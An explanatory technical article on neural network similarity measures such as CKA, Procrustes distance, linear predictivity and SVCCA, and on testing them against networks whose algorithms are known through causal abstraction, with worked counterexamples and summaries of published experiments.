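# Testing neural network similarity measures on networks whose algorithms are known

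## Similarity scores and the need for networks whose workings are known

A neural network similarity measure compares the internal activations of two networks on the same inputs and returns one number for how similar they are. Researchers use such measures to track how a layer changes during training, to compare wide networks with narrow ones, and to compare artificial networks with recordings from brains. The number is harder to interpret than to compute, because two networks can give the same answers with very different activations. The networks may solve the task by different methods, or they may only store the same intermediate results differently. Researchers can test which of these differences a score responds to by computing it on networks whose algorithms they already know.

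### The representation matrix

A layer's representation matrix contains its activations on a set of inputs. For N inputs and a layer of D neurons, the matrix has N rows and D columns. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. A score computed from the matrix applies only to those inputs.

When two networks receive the same inputs in the same order, the rows of their matrices X and Y correspond, but the columns do not. The fifth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron of the other, and the two layers may have different widths. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a single layer. Shuffling the layer's neurons and subtracting the new matrix from the old one almost never gives zero, even though the original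 order of the neurons was arbitrary.

A score therefore has to ignore some transformations of the columns. A score is invariant to a transformation if applying it to either matrix never changes the score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six groups of transformations that appear in the literature. Shuffling the neurons is the mildest. Orthogonal transformations, which include shuffles, rotate or reflect the activation space and preserve every distance and angle between inputs. Uniform scaling multiplies all activations by one positive number. An invertible linear transformation replaces X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix. It can stretch some directions and squeeze others, so distances between inputs generally change. The remaining two groups add a constant to each neuron's activations, with or without a linear map. Subtracting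 each column's mean before computing the score removes these constants.

### Four scores

In the formulas below, X and Y have centred columns, Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It starts from XXᵀ, the N-by-N table of inner products between every pair of inputs, and asks how well this table lines up with YYᵀ. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖², so the score reduces to

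CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The score ranges from 0 to 1 and can compare layers of different widths. It stays the same under orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling but generally changes under other invertible linear transformations.

Procrustes distance is what remains between the two matrices after the best rotation or reflection Q:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s),

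where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Zero means a perfect match. Orthogonal transformations leave the distance unchanged, but scaling does not, so researchers often divide each matrix by its own norm first; the distance then lies between 0 and √2. Some papers report its square. Williams and colleagues proved that the unsquared distance is a true metric: it is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. For layers of unequal width they pad the narrower matrix with zeros or reduce both to a common dimension by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

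Linear predictivity is the share of one layer's variance that a linear regression from the other layer reproduces:

R²(Y → X) = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖².

The direction of prediction matters, since Y may predict X well while X predicts Y badly. Any invertible linear transformation of the predictor Y leaves the score unchanged, but only orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling of the target X do. Implementations vary. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, then correlate predicted with actual activations on held-out inputs and average the results for the two directions. With the penalty, the score is no longer exactly invariant to every invertible linear transformation of the predictor.

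SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) is the oldest of the four as a tool for comparing trained networks in this way. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first keep, in each layer, the strongest directions that together explain 99% of the variance. They then look for one direction in each layer such that activations along the two correlate as strongly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With m directions in the smaller of the two reduced layers, the score is the mean of these correlations:

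SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ) / m.

The second step on its own is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, and Raghu and colleagues claim the same for the whole method. Kornblith and colleagues say this holds only if the transformation does not change which directions make up the 99%. The whole method is always invariant to orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling.

All four scores ignore the order of the inputs. Another score, dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), is used for recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step. It fits a rule to each network's states that describes how they change over time, then compares the rules.

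Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity score should ignore. Raghu and colleagues favour invariance to all invertible linear transformations. One reason is that if the next layer multiplies X by weights W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues object that scale carries information, because gradient descent is sensitive to these transformations and networks trained from different starting weights tend to have similar directions of largest variance. They also prove that a score with this invariance cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Linear predictivity, for example, is then always perfect, because a regression with that many independent predictors fits any target exactly.

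### Checking a score against something known

A CKA of 0.8 has no agreed meaning. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) measures, for five sets of brain recordings, how high a synthetic dataset must score before it encodes the task variables as well as the recordings do. The required score depends on the measure and the recordings, and for CKA and plain linear regression even a score near 1 does not guarantee that the synthetic dataset encodes the variables that well. Low scores are no easier to interpret. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function and match exactly under a weaker notion of alignment. Duplicating features is enough to cause this.

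The meaning of some scores can be derived mathematically. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations of two layers constrains how much the outputs of decoders trained on those layers can differ on average. This result concerns the information a decoder can extract from a layer, not how the network produced that information or what it does with it next.

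For anything beyond this, a score needs an outside check, and the easiest is to compare the networks' outputs. If two networks' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifier accounts for the whole difference. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tests scores against differences in accuracy. Bo and colleagues tested scores against the behaviour of 19 vision models and found that CKA and Procrustes distance tracked it best, and linear predictivity only moderately. The check works in only one direction, because networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, as Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey.

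Another check uses training history. The experimenter trains groups of networks under different conditions and expects higher similarity scores within groups than between them. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) do this in *ReSi*, using scrambled labels and shortcuts planted in the data. The check requires no theory of how the networks work internally, but it assumes that the training conditions produced the expected differences. This assumption may be wrong, because networks may learn the same solution under different conditions or different solutions under the same conditions.

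The rest of the subject is about checking similarity scores against the networks' algorithms. A network's algorithm is the sequence of intermediate results by which it gets from input to output. It is harder to obtain than the network's outputs or training history, and neither of those can substitute for it.

### Two programs with the same outputs

One simple task is to decide whether a list of three numbers, each of them 1, 2 or 3, is a permutation of 1, 2, 3. For example, [3, 1, 2] is a permutation, but [1, 2, 2] is not. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a longer version of this task, with six programs that solve it. One possible program sorts the list and compares the result with [1, 2, 3]. Another counts how many times each entry appears in the list and answers yes if every count is 1. Counting works because three entries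 without repeats must include all three numbers. The two programs give the same answer for all 27 possible lists, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

The programs do differ in their intermediate results. Sorting turns [1, 2, 2] and [2, 1, 2] into the same list, but their counts are 1, 2, 2 and 2, 1, 2. The inputs [1, 2, 2] and [3, 1, 1] have equal counts but different sorted lists. The programs therefore place the inputs at different distances from one another, which a similarity score could detect.

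A small calculation shows whether the scores above do pick it up. Suppose that three neurons in one network hold the sorted list and three neurons in another hold the counts. For contrast, take two networks that both sort. The first stores the smallest number at ten times its size, the second stores the largest number at ten times its size, and in each the next layer's weights divide the factor out again. Over the 27 lists the scores are these:

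| Score | Two sorters, scaled differently | Unscaled sorter and counter |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Procrustes distance (matrices scaled to norm 1) | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Linear predictivity, R² | 1.00 in both directions | 0.44 from sorter to counter, 0.13 from counter to sorter |
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.27 |

Linear CKA is lower for the two networks that run the same program than for the two that run different programs. Procrustes distance is nearly the same for both pairs, while linear predictivity and SVCCA order them correctly. The factor of ten was chosen to produce this effect, and with a smaller factor CKA would also have ordered the pairs correctly. Still, this ranking of the measures is roughly the reverse of the one Bo and colleagues found when they checked the measures against behaviour, which is a reason to keep that check separate from the check against known programs.

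### The two-sided test

A score that tracks algorithms must separate networks that run different algorithms and group networks that run the same one, even if their random seeds, widths and weights differ. Meeting only one of these requirements is trivial, since a score that always returned 1 would group perfectly and a score that dropped to 0 at any difference in weights would separate perfectly. Ding and colleagues use the statistical terms sensitivity and specificity for the corresponding requirements when scores are checked against outputs.

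The test needs no threshold for a "high" score, because it checks whether pairs of networks that share an algorithm score as more similar than pairs that do not. CKA's two values in the table above show that it fails this test, although neither value means much alone.

The choice of networks matters as much as the choice of score. If the networks that share an algorithm are near copies of one another, grouping them is weak evidence that a score detects the algorithm. A score may also separate networks by architecture rather than by algorithm when the two vary together. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), for example, both SVCCA and CKA scores for trained recurrent networks clustered by architecture on the tasks studied. A fair test therefore either varies the architecture within each algorithm or uses the same architecture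 for all of them.

### Planted and reverse-engineered mechanisms

An experimenter can know a network's algorithm by building it in, which makes the algorithm a planted mechanism. In the purest case, a compiler translates a written program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, so the label saying which algorithm the network runs is as reliable as the compiler. Sun and Toneva describe such compiled transformers as minimal, with only the components the program needs, and with hard attention, in which each position either reads from another position or ignores it. Ordinary training does not produce networks like this. A compromise is to train a new, larger network under the constraint that when the experimenter overwrites one of its intermediate results, its output changes as the compiled network's would. This brings the weights closer to those of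 ordinary trained networks, but the label now depends on how well training met the constraint.

The alternative is to train a network in the usual way and then reverse-engineer its mechanism. Researchers have done this with small networks that learned modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face). They have also done it with recurrent networks, by finding fixed points (states that the network's update leaves unchanged or nearly so) and reconstructing the computation from their arrangement. Because these networks came out of ordinary training, results on them bear more directly on the networks that people want to compare. But the algorithm attributed to each network is a hypothesis. Sun and Toneva call the search for candidate algorithms ad hoc, and they cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues which found that one circuit (the part of a network responsible for a behaviour) can fit several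 algorithms, and that one algorithm can fit several circuits.

If a score rates two compiled transformers as different when they run the same program, the score is wrong. However, a score that succeeds on compiled transformers may not succeed on trained ones. When a score disagrees with a label obtained by reverse engineering, the disagreement alone does not show whether the score or the analysis behind the label is wrong.

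## What it means for two networks to run the same algorithm

Saying that two networks run the same algorithm requires a definition of "algorithm" that applies to both written programs and trained weights. Interpretability researchers usually take this definition from the theory of causal models.

### Algorithms as causal models

A causal model consists of variables, a function for each variable that computes its value from the input and other variables, and an order of computation in which no variable depends on a later one. The variables are the intermediate results in a symbolic program and the activations in a neural network, so *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses causal models for both.

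Two algorithms can add three digits x, y and z in different orders. The left-first algorithm computes S = x + y and then S + z, while the right-first algorithm computes T = y + z and then x + T. Their outputs always agree, so telling them apart requires an intervention. The usual one is the interchange intervention, which runs the algorithm on one input but sets one variable to the value it takes on another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with the left-first algorithm. On (1, 2, 3) the algorithm returns 6. Setting S to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The right-first algorithm also returns 12 when T takes its value from (4, 5, 6), so this pair of inputs does not distinguish the two algorithms. With (4, 5, 9) as the other input, left-first returns 12 and right-first returns 15.

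### Causal abstraction

A network carries out an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This requires an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm to its own part of the network and gives a rule for reading the variable's value from that part. The alignment must meet two conditions:

- **Matching values.** On every input, the value read from the network equals the value that the algorithm computes.
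- **Matching effects.** Intervening on the network and then reading off the algorithm's variables gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention in the algorithm.

If τ is the reading rule and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, the second condition is

τ(network after intervention I) = algorithm after intervention ω(I).

The second condition matters because a network can contain a value that it never uses. Researchers test this condition with interchange interventions, which swap some of the network's activations for those it produces on another input. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's output under the corresponding swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this accuracy as a measure of how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

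Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, which hold x + y and z, and an output that adds them. The left-first algorithm meets both conditions. The right-first algorithm fails the condition on values. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give the activations (3, 3), but T = y + z is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no function of the activations can give T.

Now add a third hidden neuron that holds y and has an outgoing weight of zero. Call this network P, with activations h₁ = x + y, h₂ = z and h₃ = y. The variable T is now readable as h₂ + h₃. It can even have the right effects, if the experimenter may intervene in new coordinates:

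a = h₁ − h₃ = x,  t = h₂ + h₃ = y + z,  b = h₃ = y.

The output h₁ + h₂ equals a + t, so overwriting t while holding a and b fixed changes the output exactly as the right-first algorithm requires. For the input (1, 2, 3), with t taken from (4, 5, 9), the activations change from (3, 3, 2) to (3, 12, 2) and the output is 15. Network P passes the test for right-first even though its first neuron adds x and y, its third neuron has no influence on the output, and no input digit would set its second neuron to 12.

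The result changes if the experimenter may only rotate the coordinates. Rotations keep perpendicular directions perpendicular, and the directions in P that carry x and y + z are not perpendicular. P is therefore only left-first under rotations, although it is both left-first and right-first when all invertible linear maps are allowed.

### Why "same algorithm" needs a level

The level of a comparison is the choice of which variables the algorithm has and which alignments count. Without that choice, the question whether two networks run the same algorithm has no useful answer. The argument runs as follows:

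1. Every network has many correct causal models. The coarsest has a single variable, the output, computed from the input in one step. The finest has a variable for every neuron.
2. Two networks with the same outputs have the same one-step model.
3. Two networks with different weights generally have different neuron-by-neuron models, and two networks of different widths do not even have the same variables.
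4. So if agreement at some level is enough, all networks with the same outputs run the same algorithm. If agreement at every level is necessary, hardly any two networks do unless one is a copy of the other.
5. The permissive reading reduces to a comparison of outputs and the strict one to a comparison of weights. Anything in between requires someone to pick a level, and the networks do not single one out.

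Theoretical computer science also requires fixing the level of abstraction before comparing behaviour. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) counts two algorithms as equivalent only if they have the same states, initial states and vocabulary.

Sun and Toneva prove a formal version of the permissive half of this argument. They show three things about two networks that give the same outputs on a task. First, each network has an abstraction that is a relabelling of the other's, which they prove using the one-step model. Second, both networks are abstractions of a third network that runs the two side by side and averages their outputs. Third, if each network has at least one variable that never affects its output, a one-to-one translation exists between the two networks themselves. The proof packs all of one network's working variables into the other's unused one, much as the idle third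 neuron of P made room for a second algorithm.

The translation in the last part relies on a one-to-one correspondence, which exists between spaces of any two dimensions. When the dimensions differ, no such correspondence is continuous, so nobody could fit one to data. The theorem is therefore a reason to restrict alignments, but it isn't evidence that trained networks with equal outputs work alike.

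### Fixing the variables is not enough

Many explanations remain even after the kind of variable is chosen. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They fixed the kind of variable in advance by allowing only explanations built from logic gates, then enumerated the candidates in two ways.

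They first looked for circuits that reproduce the network's outputs on their own. They found 85 perfect ones, and on average about 536 different combinations of logic gates were consistent with each circuit's activations. They then took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose activations matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

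As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but the decline stopped being significant beyond four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

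These totals overstate the problem for comparing networks, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and location doesn't affect whether two networks are labeled as running the same algorithm. Their result that two different algorithms both match one network perfectly still applies. They point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts and controls the network well. Ambiguity is a bigger problem for labels used to test similarity scores, because a network that counts as running both A and B is neither clearly the same as nor clearly different from a network that runs A.

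### Alignments that fit anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment may be any one-to-one transformation of each layer, however complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, given four further assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable. Every layer must keep all inputs distinguishable, which P does but the two-neuron adder above does not. Every layer must be able to produce every output. And the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The match covers interventions with values that arise from actual inputs, which is the kind used in practice.

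The experiments go beyond the theorem because some of the networks could not do the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation (equal or unequal). With flexible non-linear maps, an algorithm that first checks whether each pair is equal matched an untrained, randomly initialised network on over 80% of interventions. Language models had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed how well the model did the task.

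Sutter and colleagues describe the theorem's construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and their own maps had low accuracy on names absent from the training data. An alignment that carries over to new inputs is therefore better evidence than one that fits only its training inputs. One of their algorithms, which copies the first vector before computing the answer, stayed near 50% accuracy even with their non-linear maps, which they attribute to the maps being too small. They give no general rule for how complex an alignment may be, and advise deciding case by case.

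Restricting alignments to linear maps does not solve the problem, as P shows. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that in trained networks, too, linear maps can join causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a variable. In one grammatical task, the more flexible linear maps made the gender of the subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations are less prone to this, but they failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility. For some networks, no linear map would work. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a plainly non-linear code.

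### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva propose choosing the allowed alignments first and then comparing all the networks that implement each algorithm. For a fixed architecture, a setting of the weights implements algorithm A if A is an abstraction of the resulting network under one of the allowed alignments, up to a small error in the output. Two algorithms are equivalent when every weight setting that implements either one also implements the other. Finding one network that implements both does not establish equivalence, because another network may implement only one of them.

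The Hausdorff distance between two algorithms' sets of implementations measures how close the algorithms are to being equivalent. It is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For the sets of numbers {0, 1} and {0, 1, 5}, the distance is 4, because 0 and 1 are in both sets and 5 is 4 away from 1, the nearest number in the other set. For implementations, the distance between two members is the difference between their activations on the task's inputs. A Hausdorff distance of zero means that every implementation of either algorithm has implementations of the other arbitrarily close to it.

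Whether left-first and right-first addition count as one algorithm depends on which alignments are allowed. The comparison covers all networks in which three hidden neurons hold weighted sums of the digits and the output is a weighted sum of the neurons. If every invertible linear map is allowed, any correct adder whose three neurons are linearly independent implements both orders of addition. An adder whose neurons are dependent becomes independent after an arbitrarily small change to its weights, so the Hausdorff distance between the left-first and right-first sets of networks is zero, and the two orders are one algorithm. If only rotations are allowed, a right-first network must hold x and y + z in perpendicular directions. No network close to the left-first network that stores x + y, z and 0 meets this condition, so the distance is above zero and the two orders are different algorithms.

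### Does the choice of alignments decide the result?

One objection to this definition is that it moves the dispute from what counts as the same algorithm to which alignments are allowed. Sun and Toneva describe the two extremes. If the algorithm is the full network and only one alignment is allowed, only that network implements it, and any change to its activations makes a different algorithm. If the algorithm is the one-step model and every alignment is allowed, all networks with the same outputs implement it.

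Whatever alignment is chosen for its hidden layer, the two-neuron adder cannot be right-first, because the layer lacks the necessary information. Once the alignments are fixed, whether two sets of implementations coincide has a definite mathematical answer. A definition is better if it states the choice of alignments, because readers can then repeat the comparison under other choices and see which labels stay the same.

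The objection is more serious when an experimenter uses the label to test a similarity score. Let network Q have hidden activations x, y + z and y, and the same output weights as P. An invertible linear map turns P's hidden layer into Q's. If only rotations are allowed as alignments, P is left-first only and Q is right-first only, so the correct label is "different". If all invertible linear maps are allowed, both networks implement both orders, so this test does not distinguish them and the label is "same". Over the 1,000 possible inputs, linear predictivity between the two layers is 1 in both directions, while linear CKA is 0.75. An experimenter who allows only rotations will therefore fault linear predictivity for missing a difference, while one who allows every invertible linear map will fault CKA for reporting a difference that does not exist. A score has a built-in advantage when it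 ignores the same transformations that the experimenter allows as alignments.

### Labels must state their level

A test of similarity scores that labels networks "same" or "different" must also state the variables of the algorithm, the allowed alignments, and the interventions that the experimenter used to check the match. For a planted mechanism, the source program supplies the variables, but the experimenter still has to choose the level of detail. Four of Sun and Toneva's six programs for detecting permutations begin by sorting the list and differ only in how they check the result, so they count as one algorithm if the description is "sort, then check" and as four if it includes the individual steps. When Sun and Toneva compare networks without knowing their programs, using a score called congruity, the level depends entirely on which interventions they use to generate variants of each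 network. For a reverse-engineered mechanism, the analyst chooses the variables after training, so two analysts can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about its label.

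## How a score can change while the computation stays the same

Some changes to a network alter its activations but not its algorithm. One is to rescale a neuron and undo the change in the next layer's weights, as in the two sorters. Another is to add a neuron that no later layer uses, as in network P. For linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, one can calculate exactly how much such changes shift a similarity score.

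### Two counterexamples, worked here

These calculations follow from the formulas for the scores and do not come from a published source.

Take a network with two linear layers, whose weights are W₁ and W₂. Inserting an invertible matrix G after the first layer and its inverse before the second leaves the output for an input x unchanged:

W₂G⁻¹ · GW₁x = W₂W₁x.

The hidden activations do change. Suppose the hidden layer has two neurons and its activations X are whitened, meaning that the neurons are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Dividing by the number of inputs, which cancels in the score, gives XᵀX = I. Let G = diag(10, 1), so that the new activations Y = XG differ only in a first neuron ten times as large. Then

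- ‖YᵀX‖² = 10² + 1² = 101
- ‖XᵀX‖ = √(1² + 1²) = √2
- ‖YᵀY‖ = √(100² + 1²) = √10,001
- CKA = 101 / (√2 · √10,001) ≈ 0.71.

Linear predictivity is still 1 in both directions, because a regression can multiply by G or by its inverse. Stretching the neuron further barely lowers CKA, which tends to 1/√2. In a wider layer with D whitened neurons, the limit is 1/√D, so stretching one neuron among 100 can bring CKA close to 0.1.

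The second counterexample starts from a network whose hidden layer is a single neuron with variance 1. Add three neurons that also have variance 1, are uncorrelated with the first and with one another, and have outgoing weights of zero. They might hold parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task. Now YᵀX has a single non-zero entry, 1, and YᵀY is the 4-by-4 identity matrix, so

CKA = 1 / (1 · √4) = 0.5.

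With k unused neurons, CKA is 1/√(1 + k). The size of their activations matters even more than their number. A single unused neuron whose activations have a standard deviation of 10 lowers CKA to 0.01.

Unused activity can also raise a score. Let one network compute a feature a and another compute an unrelated feature b, each with variance 1, and give both the same unused neuron with a standard deviation of 10. All four scores are then close to perfect:

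| Score | Same function, one neuron stretched | Same function, three unused neurons added | Different functions, large unused neuron in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance (matrices scaled to norm 1) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Linear predictivity, R² | 1.00 in both directions | 1.00 from the wider layer, 0.25 from the narrower | 0.99 in both directions |
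| SVCCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CKA and Procrustes distance rate the two networks that compute different things as the most similar of the three pairs. SVCCA rates all three pairs as identical. In the last column, it does so because the unused neuron carries just over 99% of the variance, so the first step of SVCCA discards the only neuron each network uses.

### Which solutions leave the activations free

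The counterexamples are possible networks, but training may not produce them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every setting of a two-layer linear network's weights that reaches the lowest possible training error. They then pick out the settings that also minimise some further quantity. In the table below, X is the matrix of hidden activations on the training inputs.

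| Type of solution | Also minimises | Inner products between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing further | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique |

In the first two rows, the hidden activations can vary widely. For a task about items in a hierarchy, for example, Braun and colleagues chose a solution in which the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. In the last two rows, the activations can only be rotated or reflected.

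To see why a penalty on the weights has this effect, suppose a hidden neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, and the task requires their product to be 4. The squares of 1 and 4 add up to 17, while the squares of 2 and 2 add up to 8. The penalty therefore favors equal weights, which reverses the stretching in the first counterexample. It also removes the unused neurons in the second, because their incoming weights increase the sum without affecting the output. Since CKA and Procrustes distance ignore rotations, two minimum weight-norm networks trained on the same data get perfect scores on both measures.

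However, a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network generally do not match, even when they compute the same function. In the hierarchy task, the inner products in the minimum representation-norm network reflect only the hierarchy, while those in the minimum weight-norm network also depend on how similar the inputs are to one another. The two networks match when the inputs are whitened.

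Noise in the inputs adds a term to the expected error that favours least-squares solutions. This term depends only on the product W₂W₁, so it does not restrict the hidden layer. Good performance on a second dataset does not restrict the hidden layer either. But noise in the weights, if its variance in each layer is suitably scaled, adds a term proportional to ‖X‖² + ‖W₂‖², so only the minimum representation-norm solutions have the lowest expected error.

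Braun and colleagues then let networks drift at random among solutions of the same type and compared them as they drifted. Linear predictivity depended mostly on the types of the two solutions, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. It was lowest when a minimum-norm network was used to predict a least-squares one, because the least-squares network also represented input directions that the task did not need. They also tried representational similarity analysis (RSA), which is closely related to CKA. RSA tabulates how similar each network's responses are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two tables. Its scores were constant between minimum-norm networks but fluctuated unpredictably when either network was less constrained.

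Non-linear networks can also have different hidden activations but the same output, although nobody has a full description of their solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. When they instead added unused neurons or rescaled existing ones, noise in the weights harmed the altered networks' performance more than the original's.

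These results make the two counterexamples less worrying for networks trained from small initial weights or with a penalty on large ones. Neither condition applies to a compiler that writes weights directly, so two compiled networks can differ in ways that training would have removed.

### Features that take up unequal shares of the variance

Ordinary training can also produce signals whose size doesn't match their importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. The networks learned to compute both features perfectly on inputs outside the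 training data.

A linear regression in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless attributed over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer to the easy feature and about 5% to the hard one. The weaker signal still controlled the network's answer about the hard feature. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues could flip that answer on every test input by pushing the activations along the hard feature's direction, without changing the answer about the easy feature. Flipping the answer about the easy feature took a larger push.

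Part of the gap arises because the networks learned the easy feature first. Training them on the hard feature first narrowed it. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR of two inputs as "at least one, but not both" or as "only the first, or only the second", and the intermediate results differ. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all activity related to its four inputs. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%.

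Transformers and image networks also showed the bias towards easy features, with exceptions. Fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature when training used the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons). Residual networks, an image architecture with connections that skip layers, favoured shape over colour when classifying single objects, even though they learned colour first.

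The formula for CKA shows how strongly a feature's share of the variance can affect a score. Suppose a layer stores only an easy and a hard feature, in perpendicular directions with variances of 50 and 5. Its CKA with a layer that stores only the easy feature is 50/√(50² + 5²), or 0.995. With a layer that stores only the hard feature, it is 0.10. The scores differ tenfold because the variances do, even though the first network computes both features equally well.

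The trained networks showed the same pattern under RSA. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that each computed a pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance, which is less directly driven by variance, gave similar results.

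Some of these low scores may be correct, because two networks trained on the same hard feature could have learned different algorithms for it. Lampinen and colleagues use "computation" to mean what a network outputs, so their labels do not specify which algorithm computes the hard feature. The near match between the two-feature networks and the easy-only networks is better evidence against RSA, since the two-feature networks carry out a whole computation that the easy-only networks lack.

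### High scores for networks that use different features

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) planted a feature to produce a misleadingly high score. They trained one image network on ordinary photographs from ten categories, and others on the same photographs with one pixel altered at a position that revealed the category. The second group relied entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and near chance when it was absent. Its presence made no difference to the first network. The label "different algorithms" is unusually secure here because it holds on any description that includes which parts of the input matter.

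The researchers chose the pixel positions using the first network's activations. In one version, categories that the first network represented similarly had pixels close together. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was then almost as high as between two networks trained on ordinary photographs. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's activations or arranged in the opposite way. It was also low for all the pixel networks on images without the pixel.

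The result also held for recordings from macaque visual cortex. Networks that relied on a small patch in each image matched the recordings as well as networks trained on natural images did, provided that the experimenters had arranged the patches to mirror the recordings. A further experiment with human brain data used an arrangement that could more plausibly occur in a real dataset. It followed only the ordinary hierarchy of categories, placing the pixels for animate things near one another and those for faces nearer still. This was enough to equal the score of a network trained on natural images, while random positions gave a lower score.

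The experiments by Dujmović and colleagues show that a high score on one set of inputs is weak evidence of similar computation. Removing the pixel exposed the difference, but an experimenter has to suspect a particular feature before removing it. Dujmović and colleagues do not claim that such confounds explain published similarities between networks and brains, which would require finding the confound in each case.

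### Comparing networks by intervention

One response to all these failures is to test whether one network can use the other's activations, instead of comparing the activations directly. In model stitching, an experimenter trains a map from a layer of one network to a layer of another and lets the second network finish the computation. Grant (2025) argues in *Model Alignment Search* that stitching succeeds too easily, because the map can draw on activity that the first network never uses and only has to find one pattern of activations that works for each output.

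Grant's alternative learns a rotation and a scale factor for each network. The rotation is meant to gather the activity that affects behaviour into a few coordinates and leave other activity in the remaining coordinates. The experimenter then runs the networks on different inputs, copies the behavioural coordinates from one network into the other, rotates back and checks the output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the expected output, and the score is the lowest accuracy across the directions of transfer.

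In the second counterexample, this method could ignore the three unused neurons, because copying the one useful coordinate is enough. The method can still fail on the first counterexample. If the network has two numerical outputs, each read from its own hidden neuron, then a transfer into the stretched network must multiply one coordinate by ten and leave the other unchanged, which no rotation with a single scale factor can do. The method also allows more flexible maps, but these bring back the problem of alignments that fit anything.

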